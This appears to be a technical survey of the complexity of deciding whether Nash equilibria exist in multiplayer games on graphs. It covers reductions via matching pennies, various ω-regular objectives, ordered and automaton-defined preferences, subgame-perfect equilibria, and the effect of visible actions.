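To keep the game in the same class, we change B's objective so that B wins every play. This is a Büchi objective whose target set contains all states, whereas the complement of a Büchi objective is a co-Büchi objective.

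The constraint has to be that A loses. If A wins some play, both players win it, so there is an equilibrium in which A wins.

Determinacy is necessary here. In matching pennies, player 1 cannot force a win, but she never loses in an equilibrium, even if player 2 does not care about the result, because she could win by turning over her coin. The hardness proofs still hold because the value problem is already hard for turn-based games, which are determined.

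The argument also works if A has finitely many possible results, ranked from worst to best. Let $v$ be the best result she can guarantee. By determinacy, B can prevent her from getting anything better. If both players use these strategies, they are in equilibrium and A gets exactly $v$. So A cannot guarantee a result $r$ if and only if some equilibrium gives her less than $r$.

The second reduction, for plain existence, adds a round of matching pennies at the start. If the coins match, the play goes to a new state *off* and stays there; otherwise it enters the original game. B wins only at *off*, while A loses there and otherwise keeps her objective. This game has an equilibrium if and only if A cannot force a win in the original game.

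- Suppose A cannot force a win. Let the players show the same side, and let B use a strategy that makes A lose if the play enters the game. B wins at *off*, and A would lose whichever side she showed.
- Suppose A can force a win. The play cannot end at *off* in an equilibrium, because A would turn over her coin and then win. It cannot enter the game either, because B would turn over his coin and win at *off*.

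The hardness proofs for Büchi, Muller and circuit goals used this construction. It cannot prove NP-hardness for reachability, safety or co-Büchi goals, because their value problems are only P-complete.

### Making a player win

The third reduction starts from a game $\mathcal{G}$ with any number of players and the constraint that player $i$ wins. We add a player D, who has no choices in $\mathcal{G}$, and a first round in which $i$ and D play matching pennies. If the coins match, the play stays at *off*, where $i$ wins and D loses. If they differ, the play enters $\mathcal{G}$ and D wins, and $i$'s result depends on the play there.

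The new game has an equilibrium if and only if $\mathcal{G}$ has one in which $i$ wins.

First suppose $\mathcal{G}$ has such an equilibrium. In the new game, $i$ and D show different sides, and everyone then follows the equilibrium of $\mathcal{G}$. Both $i$ and D win, and nobody else has a choice in the first round, so no player can gain.

Now take any equilibrium of the new game. Its outcome cannot be *off*, because D would turn over her coin and win. So the play enters $\mathcal{G}$. Player $i$ must win there, since otherwise she would turn over her own coin and win at *off*. The strategies used inside $\mathcal{G}$ form an equilibrium of $\mathcal{G}$, because a deviation that gains there would also gain in the new game. ∎

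The four-player game with seven states is this construction with C as the required winner. For several required winners, we add one round for each and use the same player D in every round. D can reach $\mathcal{G}$ on her own by choosing the right side in every round. With $k$ required winners, this adds only $2k$ states and $5k$ table entries.

Bouyer and colleagues state a more general reduction, in which an existing player of $\mathcal{G}$ can take D's place. But that player must prefer every play of $\mathcal{G}$ to *off*, including those she loses. A single objective cannot express this if she can both win and lose in $\mathcal{G}$, so the proofs for single objectives add a new player.

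### Making a player lose

The extra round gives player $i$ an alternative that she prefers to losing. It cannot rule out equilibria in which she wins, because she prefers no outcome to winning. To rule those out, we need another player who would gain by deviating.

The hardness proof for parity objectives gives each player who must lose an opponent with the opposite objective, and requires that opponent to win instead. This works only if the opposite objective is of the same type, which is true for parity and circuit objectives but not for reachability, safety, Büchi or co-Büchi objectives.

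For safety goals, Bouyer and colleagues add the matching-pennies rounds at the end of the 3SAT game. In the original game, player A chooses truth values, each clause player wants to avoid the literals in her clause, and the constraint is that all clause players lose. In the new version, after the last variable, A plays matching pennies with each clause player in turn. The play ends at $t$ if the coins match in every round, and goes to $u$ if they differ in any round. The clause players also want to avoid $t$, and A wants to avoid only $u$.

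Every equilibrium ends at $t$, because A could otherwise match all the coins and win. Every clause player loses at $t$, but one who had not yet visited any of her literals could have won by turning over her coin and going to $u$. So the play ends in an equilibrium exactly when all clause players had already lost before the final rounds.

With the earlier formula $(x_1\lor x_2\lor\neg x_3)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2\lor\neg x_3)$, if A goes through $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the second clause player has avoided all her literals, so she goes to $u$. If A goes through $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$, both clause players have already lost, and neither can gain.

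This trick depends on the game having a last round of choices, after which a safety player's earlier loss is permanent. No known reduction enforces losses for all types of goals. As a result, the exact complexity of plain existence is open for players who each want to satisfy several Büchi conditions at once. The constrained problem is NP-complete for these players, but the hard case is deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which everyone loses.

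### When players take turns

In turn-based games with ω-regular goals, the answer to the plain existence problem is always "yes", but the constrained problem can still be hard:

| Objective | Constrained existence, turn-based | Constrained existence, concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete |
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$-complete |
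| Streett | NP-complete | $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$-hard, in PSPACE |

Ummels proved the turn-based results for co-Büchi, parity and Streett goals and gave the polynomial algorithm for Büchi goals. Alluwaym and colleagues list the results for reachability and safety goals. They also recall that the constrained problem becomes PSPACE-complete for these two goals if the equilibrium must be subgame-perfect.

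Deciding whether a player can force a Streett win is coNP-complete, but the Streett problem is still in NP because the algorithm only needs to prove that certain players *cannot* force a win. For prefix-independent goals, let $W_i$ be the set of states from which player $i$ can force a win. Ummels shows that a play is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it never visits $W_i$ for any player $i$ who loses it. If the play visits $W_i$, player $i$ can deviate there and win; otherwise, the others can punish her for deviating.

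His algorithm guesses the following:

- the losing set,
- for each loser $i$, a set of states $Z_i$ and a strategy for the other players that makes $i$ lose from every state outside $Z_i$,
- a strongly connected set $U$ of states that the play can reach and stay in without entering any $Z_i$.

The algorithm then checks that the right players win if exactly the states of $U$ recur. If the guessed strategies work, each $Z_i$ contains $W_i$, so a play that avoids $Z_i$ is safe even if the two sets differ. The guessed strategies depend only on the current state, like Adam's strategies in the algorithm for Rabin goals, and the algorithm can check them in the same way.

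Brice notes that the turn-based problem with co-Büchi goals stays NP-hard even if the only constraint is that one player loses. We can show this with Ummels's 3SAT game, in which player 0 has to avoid the state $\bot$. We add a player who has no choices and whose goal is to visit all states other than $\bot$ only finitely often. She loses exactly when player 0 wins, so we can require her to lose instead of requiring player 0 to win.

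The hardness proofs use constraints that leave open whether many of the players win. Ummels shows that if the constraints settle this for all but a bounded number of players, the turn-based problem for parity goals is no harder than solving two-player parity games.

This does not carry over to concurrent games. In the earlier game where A picks clauses and B and C jointly pick literals, let A win every play. An equilibrium in which B and C lose exists if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. So the concurrent problem is coNP-hard for parity goals with only three players, even when the constraints fix every player's result.

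### Asking for good equilibria

Constraints name the players who must win or lose. If we only want a good equilibrium, we may not care who the winners are. Bhaduri studies two such problems for concurrent games, and calls the equilibria they ask for "relevant":

- Social welfare: is there an equilibrium with at least $v$ winners?
- Pareto optimality: is there an equilibrium such that no play has a strictly larger set of winners? The comparison includes plays that are not equilibrium outcomes.

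The table shows the bounds that he states, where $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}$ means polynomial time with NP questions that may depend on earlier answers.

| Objective | At least $v$ winners | Pareto-optimal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}$ |
| Büchi | in P | in P |
| Parity | NP-hard, in $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$ | in $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}$ |
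| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For most goals, the upper bound for counting winners comes from guessing a lasso, as before, and counting the winners on it. The hardness proofs use turn-based games, which always have an equilibrium, so counting winners can be hard even when existence is guaranteed. For safety and co-Büchi goals, Bhaduri gives every literal its own player. At least half of these players lose on every play, and exactly half lose only if the chosen literals are consistent and satisfy the formula.

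He leaves open whether the problem for parity goals is $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$-hard. It is, because the existence problem is the special case $v=0$. By the same observation, the problem for Büchi goals is P-complete.

A game can have equilibria without a Pareto-optimal one. In matching pennies with the option to withdraw, both players lose in the only equilibrium, but other plays have a winner.

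Bhaduri's algorithms find the largest number of winners in any equilibrium and then check whether some play has more winners. This does not match the definition of Pareto optimality, which compares sets of winners. Suppose player A chooses between a state where only she wins and a state where only B and C win. Choosing the first is an equilibrium, and it is Pareto-optimal because no play lets A win together with anyone else. The algorithms would reject it because the other play has two winners.

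For Büchi goals, we can fix this by comparing sets of winners. The players who win a play would still win if it visited infinitely often every state of the strongly connected component it ends up in. So we list the set of players who win this way in each reachable component, keep the sets that aren't strictly contained in another, and solve the constrained problem for each. This takes polynomial time.

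For the other goals, an algorithm can guess the set of winners, check that some equilibrium has exactly these winners, and check that no play has a strictly larger set of winners. For Muller goals, this needs only polynomial space. For reachability, safety, co-Büchi and parity goals, it takes nondeterministic polynomial time with an NP oracle. This bound, $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{NP}}$, is weaker than $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}$, which Bhaduri's proofs do not establish.

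His hardness proofs for Pareto optimality need repair too. In his 3SAT games, one player makes all the choices and always wins, so every play is an equilibrium outcome. A play with a maximal set of winners is then a Pareto-optimal equilibrium outcome whether or not the formula is satisfiable. For reachability goals, we can repair them by adding a round of matching pennies for each clause player, as in the third reduction. Every player then wins in every equilibrium, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

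### What holds in every equilibrium?

We may also want to know whether a condition holds in all equilibria, for example because we cannot choose which one the players will follow. This problem is the complement of a constrained existence problem, because player 1 wins in every equilibrium if and only if there is no equilibrium in which she loses.

For Büchi goals, the question therefore still takes polynomial time. For reachability, safety and co-Büchi goals, checking a condition on all equilibria is coNP-complete, because one equilibrium that violates the condition is a short proof that it fails. For parity, Rabin and Muller goals, the complexity class stays the same, because swapping "yes" and "no" answers keeps a problem in $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$ or PSPACE.

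Some conditions need more than one constrained question. To check that players 1 and 2 both win in every equilibrium, we ask whether there is an equilibrium in which player 1 loses and whether there is one in which player 2 loses. To check that every equilibrium has at least $v$ winners, we look for one with at most $v-1$. For goals where the algorithm guesses a lasso, it can count the winners directly.

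In concurrent games, we also have to check whether an equilibrium exists. Matching pennies has none, so the claims "player 1 wins in every equilibrium" and "player 1 loses in every equilibrium" are both vacuously true.

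## What if players do more than win or lose?

Suppose two radio devices can also choose how strongly they transmit. More power gives a device more bandwidth, but it drains the battery and disturbs the other device. In a small game of this kind, Bouyer and colleagues find two families of equilibria. In one, both devices stay at the lower power level forever, and in the other, both move up to the higher level and stay there. To express such trade-offs, which a single win-or-lose goal cannot capture, we can give each player several goals and an order on the combinations she may achieve.

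### Several goals and an order on them

An ordered objective consists of objectives $\Omega_1,\dots,\Omega_n$ and a preorder $\lesssim$ on $n$-bit vectors. Bit $i$ of a play's vector is 1 if the play belongs to $\Omega_i$. A preorder is a reflexive and transitive relation that may leave some vectors incomparable.

Suppose player 1 on the channel has three Büchi goals: she gets through again and again, quiet slots recur, and player 2 gets through again and again. If she sends in every slot and player 2 always waits, the vector is $(1,0,0)$. If quiet slots alternate with messages from player 2, it is $(0,1,1)$. Different orders compare these two plays differently:

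| Order | $w$ is at least as good as $v$ if | $(1,0,0)$ against $(0,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | $w$ achieves all goals, or $v$ misses one | equally good |
| Disjunction | $w$ achieves some goal, or $v$ achieves none | equally good |
| Counting | $w$ achieves at least as many goals as $v$ | $(0,1,1)$ is better |
| Subset | $w$ achieves every goal that $v$ achieves | incomparable |
| Maximise | the highest-numbered goal of $w$ is at least that of $v$ | $(0,1,1)$ is better |
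| Lexicographic | $w=v$, or $w$ achieves the first goal on which they differ | $(1,0,0)$ is better |

A Boolean circuit that reads both vectors can describe any preorder, though it may need exponential size. Polynomial size is enough for the six orders in the table. These orders are also monotonic, which means achieving more goals never makes a player worse off.

### When several goals collapse into one

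In the suspect game, Eve has to stop the remaining suspects from improving on the candidate play. A player's Büchi goal $i$ is met when the play visits its target $T_i$ infinitely often. For some orders, a player with several such goals improves on a vector $v$ exactly when the play visits a single set $\widehat T(v)$ infinitely often.

- Disjunction: if $v$ achieves nothing, $\widehat T(v)$ is the union of all targets. Otherwise it is empty, because the player cannot improve.
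- Maximise: $\widehat T(v)$ is the union of the targets numbered higher than the best goal in $v$.
- Subset: $\widehat T(v)$ is the union of the targets that $v$ misses. This counts a change to an incomparable vector as an improvement, as the definition of equilibrium used so far does.

Eve's condition is then a single co-Büchi condition, just as when each player has one Büchi goal. The component-splitting algorithm decides both existence problems in polynomial time. With reachability goals, the same sets give Eve a single safety condition, so both problems are in NP.

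Guaranteeing a result can be harder than improving on one. To guarantee $v$ in the subset order, a player has to achieve every goal in $v$. For Büchi goals, she can pursue the targets in a fixed order, so deciding whether she can guarantee $v$ takes polynomial time. For reachability goals, the same problem amounts to solving a game with several reachability conditions, which is PSPACE-complete.

Bouyer and colleagues obtain the following bounds for concurrent games. The last column covers both the plain and the constrained existence problem.

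| Order | Büchi: value | Büchi: existence | Büchi: constrained existence | Reachability: value | Reachability: existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction, maximise | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Subset | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Conjunction, lexicographic | P-complete | P-hard, in NP | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
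| Counting, monotonic circuit | coNP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For arbitrary circuits over Büchi goals, the algorithm tries all possible vectors for the players. For each player, it inserts her vector $v$ into her circuit, which then tests whether a play improves on $v$. This test is an ordinary circuit goal. The algorithm then looks for an equilibrium in which every player gets the vector chosen for her and fails to meet her new goal.

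Monotonic orders are easier because Eve does not need memory. Bouyer and colleagues show that she can replace any strategy with one that depends only on the current position. For each play of the new strategy, some play of the old one has all the same recurring states and possibly more. Since the orders are monotonic, no suspect does better under the new strategy. An algorithm can therefore guess Eve's strategy and check it by examining the strongly connected components that remain once the strategy is fixed.

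The counting order is hard even when one player makes all the choices. Suppose player B repeatedly chooses a truth value for each of the $p$ variables of a formula and then a literal from each of its clauses. For each of the $2p$ literals, player A has the goal that B uses it infinitely often. Every play meets at least $p$ of these goals, and meets exactly $p$ only if B eventually sticks to one satisfying assignment. So A is guaranteed at least $p+1$ goals exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

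For $(x_1\lor x_2\lor\neg x_3)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2\lor\neg x_3)$, B can keep choosing the values $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$, then the literals $x_1$ from the first clause and $\neg x_2$ from the second. A then achieves three goals. If B chose $x_2$ from the first clause instead, A would achieve a fourth.

### Conjunctions and lexicographic orders

A player with a conjunction of Büchi goals wins only if the play visits each of her targets infinitely often. A small Büchi automaton can check this with the same kind of counter as for co-Büchi goals. The counter moves to the next target when the play visits the current one, and the automaton accepts if the counter cycles through all the targets infinitely many times.

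The lexicographic order needs only a slightly different automaton. To test whether a play achieves at least $(1,0,1)$, the automaton waits for $T_1$ and then for $T_3$. While it waits for $T_3$, a visit to $T_2$ also completes the round, because $(1,1,0)$ is better than $(1,0,1)$. The value problem is easy because, with $n$ goals, both kinds of automaton need at most $n+1$ states.

The constrained existence problem is NP-hard because a player can lose a conjunction of objectives in several ways. Suppose one player always wins and repeatedly picks a literal from every clause of a formula. Each variable $x_i$ has its own player with two targets, the states for $x_i$ and the states for $\neg x_i$. She loses exactly when the play eventually stops visiting at least one of them. So the variables' players can all lose in the same play if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

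The exact complexity of the plain existence problem is open, but it is very unlikely to be NP-complete, because then every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. If nobody has to lose, component splitting still works, because the orders are monotonic. The algorithm only has to check deviations, and after a deviation there are few suspects. We can run one automaton for each suspect to test whether she improves. Adam then wins if some remaining suspect's automaton keeps completing rounds, which is a single Büchi condition. By the same count as for automaton goals, there are at most $|\mathrm{Tab}|^{\log_2(n+1)}$ combined automaton states, so the whole computation takes quasi-polynomial time.

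A polynomial-time algorithm would be surprising too, because it could find small cliques in graphs. Take a graph whose vertices form $k$ groups of $N$ vertices each, with $2\le k\le\log_2 N$. The task is to choose one vertex from each group so that every two chosen vertices are linked. No polynomial-time algorithm for this is known.

To turn this into a game, we use one player for each group and an extra player E. The group players simultaneously choose 0 or 1. If all choose 0, the play stays at *good*, where only E wins. Otherwise E repeatedly cycles through all pairs of groups, picking an edge between the two groups each time. Each group player has one target for each vertex $u$ of her group, namely the set of edges that meet the group at a vertex other than $u$. She misses one of her targets exactly when, from some point on, E always uses the same vertex of her group.

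We reuse the earlier reduction with a round of matching pennies and now require E to win. The play must end at *good*, and E must be able to punish any group player who chooses 1. E cannot see who deviated, so she has to make all the group players lose at once, which is possible exactly when the required clique exists. The group players have at most $N$ joint moves, so the transition table stays small. For the lexicographic order, we add *good* to all but the last target of each group player, so that a group player can improve only by achieving all her targets.

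A lexicographic order can also combine different kinds of goals. *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Lexicographic Preferences* (Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues, 2017) studies players who want first to satisfy a Büchi goal and then to minimise their long-run average cost. It shows that an algorithm can decide whether a strict Nash equilibrium in finite-memory strategies exists, even if deviating players may use infinite memory.

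### What counts as an improvement?

If a player can compare any two plays, there is only one sensible definition of equilibrium. With incomparable plays there are two:

- Every deviation must lead to a play that is at most as good for the deviator. Bouyer and colleagues use this definition.
- No deviation may lead to a play that the deviator strictly prefers. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, use this one.

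They give a one-player example where the two definitions give different answers. From $v_0$ the player can go to $v_1$ or $v_2$, where the play then stays, and she cannot compare the two results. Under the stricter definition, neither choice is an equilibrium, because neither result is at most as good as the other. Under the weaker definition, both are.

The subset order produces this situation if the player meets one goal at $v_1$ and another at $v_2$. So under the stricter definition, even a turn-based game with ω-regular goals may have no equilibrium. If we add a third state where the player meets both goals, going there is an equilibrium under either definition.

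The stricter definition helps when we do not know how the players weigh their goals. If a profile is an equilibrium for the subset order, no deviator can achieve a goal that she misses in the outcome, so the profile is an equilibrium for every monotonic order. The stricter definition also makes the subset order easier to handle, because a player improves as soon as she achieves any missing goal. Under the weaker definition she must also keep all the goals she already had, and a single target set cannot express this.

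### Comparing two plays with an automaton

A finite list of goals cannot express a preference such as "reach $T$ as soon as possible", because there are infinitely many possible arrival times. An automaton can express it by reading two plays $x$ and $y$ side by side, one state of each at a time, and accepting the pair if $y$ visits $T$ before $x$ does. It needs to remember only whether either play has visited $T$. A preference relation is ω-automatic if a deterministic parity automaton accepts exactly the pairs $(x,y)$ in which the player prefers $y$ to $x$.

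These relations include all the ordered objectives above when the goals are ω-regular. They also include comparisons of discounted sums if the discount factor is an integer greater than 1. They do not cover long-run averages in general, so the framework does not include the 2017 games with costs.

With such preferences, a turn-based game may have no equilibrium under either definition. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin give an example with one player, who can stay at $v_0$ or leave for $v_1$, where the play remains forever. She wants to reach $v_1$ as late as possible, but never reaching it is the worst result. If she leaves after $k$ rounds, she would have done better to leave after $k+1$, and if she never leaves, leaving at any time would have been better.

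Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin prove that a turn-based game always has an equilibrium, in their weaker sense, if every player's preference relation is an ω-recognisable preorder. A relation is ω-recognisable if we can divide the plays into finitely many ω-regular classes such that the preference between two plays depends only on their classes.

If the preorders are total, this follows from the same kind of argument as for win-or-lose goals. Each player has a best result that she can guarantee, and the others can prevent her from getting anything better if she deviates. If some results are incomparable, we first extend each preorder to a total one that keeps all strict preferences. An equilibrium for the total preorders is also an equilibrium for the original ones, because a player who strictly prefers a deviation under her original preorder also strictly prefers it under the total one.

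This works only if the relation is a preorder. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-player game in which the player chooses between two states $a$ and $b$ and prefers each to the other, so whichever she chooses, she would rather have chosen the other.

Less artificial preferences can have the same effect. Suppose a player ranks three options by cost, speed and reliability, and prefers one option to another if it is better on two of the three criteria:

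| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Speed | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| Reliability | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ |

If a game's only player prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, and she can choose any of the three, the game has no equilibrium.

### Two provers and a challenger

With ω-automatic preferences, an algorithm cannot simply try every combination of results, because there may be infinitely many. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin instead use a game in which the outcome takes shape during play. It has three players:

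- The first prover builds the candidate outcome $\rho$ one edge at a time.
- The challenger accepts each edge or makes the player who owns the current state deviate. After a deviation, he chooses that player's moves.
- The second prover then chooses the moves of everyone else.

The deviation produces another play $\rho'$, while the first prover continues to build $\rho$. The provers win if the challenger never deviates, or if the deviator does not prefer $\rho'$ to $\rho$. (If the relations need not be irreflexive, the game must also check that no player prefers $\rho$ to itself.)

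The first prover must not see whether the challenger has deviated. In the game where the player wants to reach $v_1$ as late as possible, a prover who could see this would always win, although the game has no equilibrium. She would propose staying at $v_0$ and, if the challenger left after $k$ rounds, let $\rho$ leave a little later, so that the deviation would be worse than $\rho$. A prover who cannot see the deviation has to choose $\rho$ in advance, and some deviation beats it.

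The original game has an equilibrium exactly when the first prover has a strategy such that, for every strategy of the challenger, the second prover has a winning reply. Solving this game with hidden information takes time exponential in the size of the graph and doubly exponential in the number of players. With a fixed number of players, the problem is in EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard.

### A smaller automaton for all equilibrium outcomes

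In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) close this gap by showing that both existence problems are PSPACE-complete for any number of players. They construct an alternating automaton that accepts exactly the equilibrium outcomes. Such an automaton has existential choices, where at least one possible continuation must accept, and universal choices, where all of them must.

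For each player $i$, the automaton reads a candidate $\rho$ and simulates a second play $\rho'$ in which $i$ may deviate. A state of the automaton records

- the current states of $\rho$ and $\rho'$,
- whether the two plays have separated yet, and
- the current state of player $i$'s preference automaton.

Before the plays separate, the other players must follow $\rho$. At player $i$'s states, the automaton makes a universal choice, which covers all her deviations. Once the plays separate, it makes existential choices for the other players, who try to stop her. It accepts if player $i$ does not prefer any resulting $\rho'$ to $\rho$. Since $\rho$ is the input, the automaton cannot change it in response to a deviation, so there is no need to hide information.

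A play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it passes this test for every player. The combined automaton begins with a universal choice among the players, so its size is the sum of the sizes for the individual players rather than their product. With graph states $V$ and preference automata $\mathcal A_i$, it has

$$\sum_i O(|V|^2\cdot|\mathcal A_i|)$$

states. Polynomial memory is enough to decide whether an alternating parity automaton accepts anything. The same method works if the outcome also has to satisfy a formula of linear temporal logic. The lower bound already holds for a single player, since it can be hard to tell whether some play is one to which she prefers no other.

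### Subgame-perfect equilibria

A subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out non-credible threats, may not exist even when there are only three outcomes and both players rank them strictly. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues recall a known example. At $a$, player 1 can continue to $b$ or stop at $c$. At $b$, player 2 can return to $a$ or stop at $d$. Player 1 prefers $d$ to $c$, and $c$ to continuing forever. Player 2 prefers continuing forever to $d$, and $d$ to $c$.

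There is no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose player 1 plans to stop at some visit to $a$. Then player 2 would stop at $b$ just before it, because she prefers $d$ to $c$. Player 1 would therefore continue at all earlier visits, since this leads to $d$. So he can plan to stop at one visit at most. After that visit he never stops, so player 2 never stops either, and the play continues forever. But player 1 would rather stop than continue forever. The same argument applies if he never plans to stop.

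For ω-recognisable preferences, Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues show that the constrained existence problem for subgame-perfect equilibria is EXPTIME-complete, even with two players. Their algorithm uses one prover, who announces a result for each player and must announce new ones whenever a challenger makes a player deviate. The player who deviates must not prefer the new result to those announced earlier in the same series of deviations. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete even if each player has only three possible results.

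They also prove that the constrained problem for Nash equilibria is EXPTIME-complete in this setting. This is compatible with the PSPACE result because the input here contains a separate automaton for each result. Combining $m$ such automata with $q$ states each into one preference automaton may require around $q^m$ states. If the number of results per player is fixed, this growth is polynomial, and the Nash problem is again PSPACE-complete.

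All these results for preferences given by automata apply to turn-based games. The alternating automaton tests each player separately, which is not enough when players move at the same time. In the earlier game where players 1 and 2 answer yes or no, the outcome *agree* would pass both tests, because player 3 can deter either of them, but not both at once. An automaton for concurrent games would have to track all the suspects together, with a preference automaton for each. Since the set of suspects after a deviation is small, the automaton should become only quasi-polynomially larger.

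### Goals that count visits

The equilibrium problems are undecidable for goals that compare numbers of visits. Bouyer and colleagues prove this for goals defined by Presburger formulas, which describe whole numbers using addition and comparison but not multiplication. They use a game to simulate a program that can increase or decrease two counters and test whether they are zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind halts.

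The game has three players, $A_1$, $A_2$ and B. Each counter $c_i$ has two sets of states, $S_i$ and $T_i$. The play visits $S_i$ to increase the counter and $T_i$ to decrease it, so the value of $c_i$ is the number of visits to $S_i$ minus the number of visits to $T_i$. Player $A_i$ wins if the play visits both sets the same finite number of times. Player B wins if the program reaches its halting state. We may assume that both counters are positive there, so $A_1$ and $A_2$ lose if B wins.

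When the program tests a counter, B has to claim either that it is zero or that it is not. Player $A_i$ can punish a false claim:

- If B claims that $c_i$ is not zero, $A_i$ can end the simulation at once. She wins by doing so exactly when the counter is zero.
- If B claims that $c_i$ is zero, $A_i$ can leave the simulation and add visits to either $S_i$ or $T_i$, at least one but otherwise as many as she likes. She can make the numbers equal exactly when the counter was not zero.

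Suppose the counter is 2. If B claims it is zero, $A_i$ can visit $T_i$ twice more and win. If B correctly claims it is not zero and $A_i$ ends the simulation, the numbers still differ by 2, and she loses.

The program halts if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which B wins and the other two lose. If the program halts, B can win by making only true claims, and then neither $A_1$ nor $A_2$ can gain by leaving. Conversely, in any such equilibrium all of B's claims along the outcome must be true, since otherwise $A_1$ or $A_2$ would leave and win. The outcome therefore follows the program correctly until the program halts.

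This shows that the constrained existence problem is undecidable. With small changes to the tests, one player can replace $A_1$ and $A_2$, so two players are enough. Giving B's opponent the opposite goal then makes the game zero-sum, which shows that the value problem is undecidable. Adding a round of matching pennies at the start extends undecidability to the plain existence problem.

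## What if players see the actions, or see less than the state?

So far, we have assumed that strategies depend only on the visited states, which Bouyer and colleagues consider realistic for distributed systems. This assumption is also more general, because we can encode a game with visible actions as one with hidden actions.

Hiding the actions makes some problems harder and makes the equilibria depend on how the modeller draws the graph. Merging two equivalent states can destroy an equilibrium, as happens with *forkA* and *forkB*.

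Gutierrez and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in strategies based on states is still an equilibrium if strategies may also depend on past actions. A deviator gains nothing from seeing the actions, because she faces fixed pure strategies and can work out in advance which actions to choose. The other players can ignore the extra information. So if an equilibrium exists with hidden actions, one also exists with visible actions. The converse fails, because the game with seven states has an equilibrium only if C sees the actions. Visible actions can therefore add equilibria, and a condition that holds in every equilibrium with hidden actions may fail in one of these.

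### Putting the last move into the state

Bouyer and colleagues say that the encoding is easy but do not spell it out. One way is to make the last move part of the state. The new states are pairs $(s,m)$, where $m$ is the move that led to $s$, and the new transition table is

$$\mathrm{Tab}'((s,m),m')=(\mathrm{Tab}(s,m'),\,m').$$

The objectives depend only on the first component. Apart from the start state, we need at most one new state for each entry of the old table, so the table grows at most quadratically.

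On the channel with three devices, the move alone determines the next state. We can therefore replace the five states by eight, one for each move, and the table grows from 40 to 64 entries. The state *clash* splits into four, which record whether players 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or all three sent.

Suppose Eve proposes $m$ in the suspect game of the new game, and the next state records the move $m'$. There are three cases:

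- If $m'=m$, nobody is ruled out.
- If $m'$ differs from $m$ only in the action of player $A$, then $A$ is the only suspect.
- If at least two actions differ, there are no suspects.

So after the first deviation, Eve never has to punish two players at once. For parity goals, this means her winning positions have short proofs, as in turn-based games. An algorithm can guess these proofs together with the lasso, so constrained existence is in NP. The problem is already NP-hard for turn-based games, so it is NP-complete when players see the actions, compared with $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$-complete when actions are hidden.

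The same argument works for Streett goals. Deciding whether Eve can defeat a single suspect is in NP for these goals, so constrained existence is again NP-complete if the players see the actions. The exact complexity with hidden actions is open.

Visible actions don't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Matching pennies still has none, because the players see each other's coins only after choosing. With two players, it makes no difference whether they see the actions, because a player who has followed her strategy knows that any deviation was the other player's.

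### Systems that behave alike

Bisimilar games can match each other step by step, using the same moves and passing through states where the same basic facts hold. In an example from Gutierrez and colleagues, player 1 wants to reach *win1*, player 2 wants to reach *win2*, and player 3 wants to avoid both. If players 1 and 2 both choose $a$ at the start, the play goes to *calm* and stays there, so only player 3 wins. If only player 1 switches to $b$, the play goes to *call1*, and if only player 2 does, the play goes to *call2*.

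At both of these states, players 1 and 2 each choose $a$ or $b$, while player 3 names one of these two players and guesses that player's choice. If the guess is right, the play goes to *calm*; otherwise, the named player wins.

Going straight to *calm* is an equilibrium outcome. Player 3 names player 2 at *call1* and player 1 at *call2*, so neither player 1 nor player 2 can win by deviating.

Now merge *call1* and *call2* into a single state *call*. The new game is bisimilar to the old one, but it has no equilibrium:

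- If the play goes straight to *calm*, the player whom player 3 plans to name at *call* gains by going there and making the guess wrong.
- If the play reaches *call* and the guess is right, the named player gains by switching.
- If the play reaches *call* and the guess is wrong, player 3 gains by correcting it.

Gutierrez and colleagues compare several kinds of strategies:

| A strategy may depend on | *call1* and *call2* separate | Merged into *call* |
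|---|---|---|
| the moves played | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| the states visited | equilibrium | no equilibrium |
| the basic facts that hold at the states visited | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |
| the states visited, but with the same action after bisimilar histories | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

The two games have different equilibria only if strategies can depend freely on the visited states. With the other three kinds of strategy, bisimilar games always have the same equilibria. If strategies depend on moves, player 3 knows who deviated in both games. If they depend on facts, or have to treat bisimilar histories alike, she cannot use the difference between *call1* and *call2* even where it exists. So we can ensure that bisimilar games have the same equilibria by letting strategies use either more information or less.

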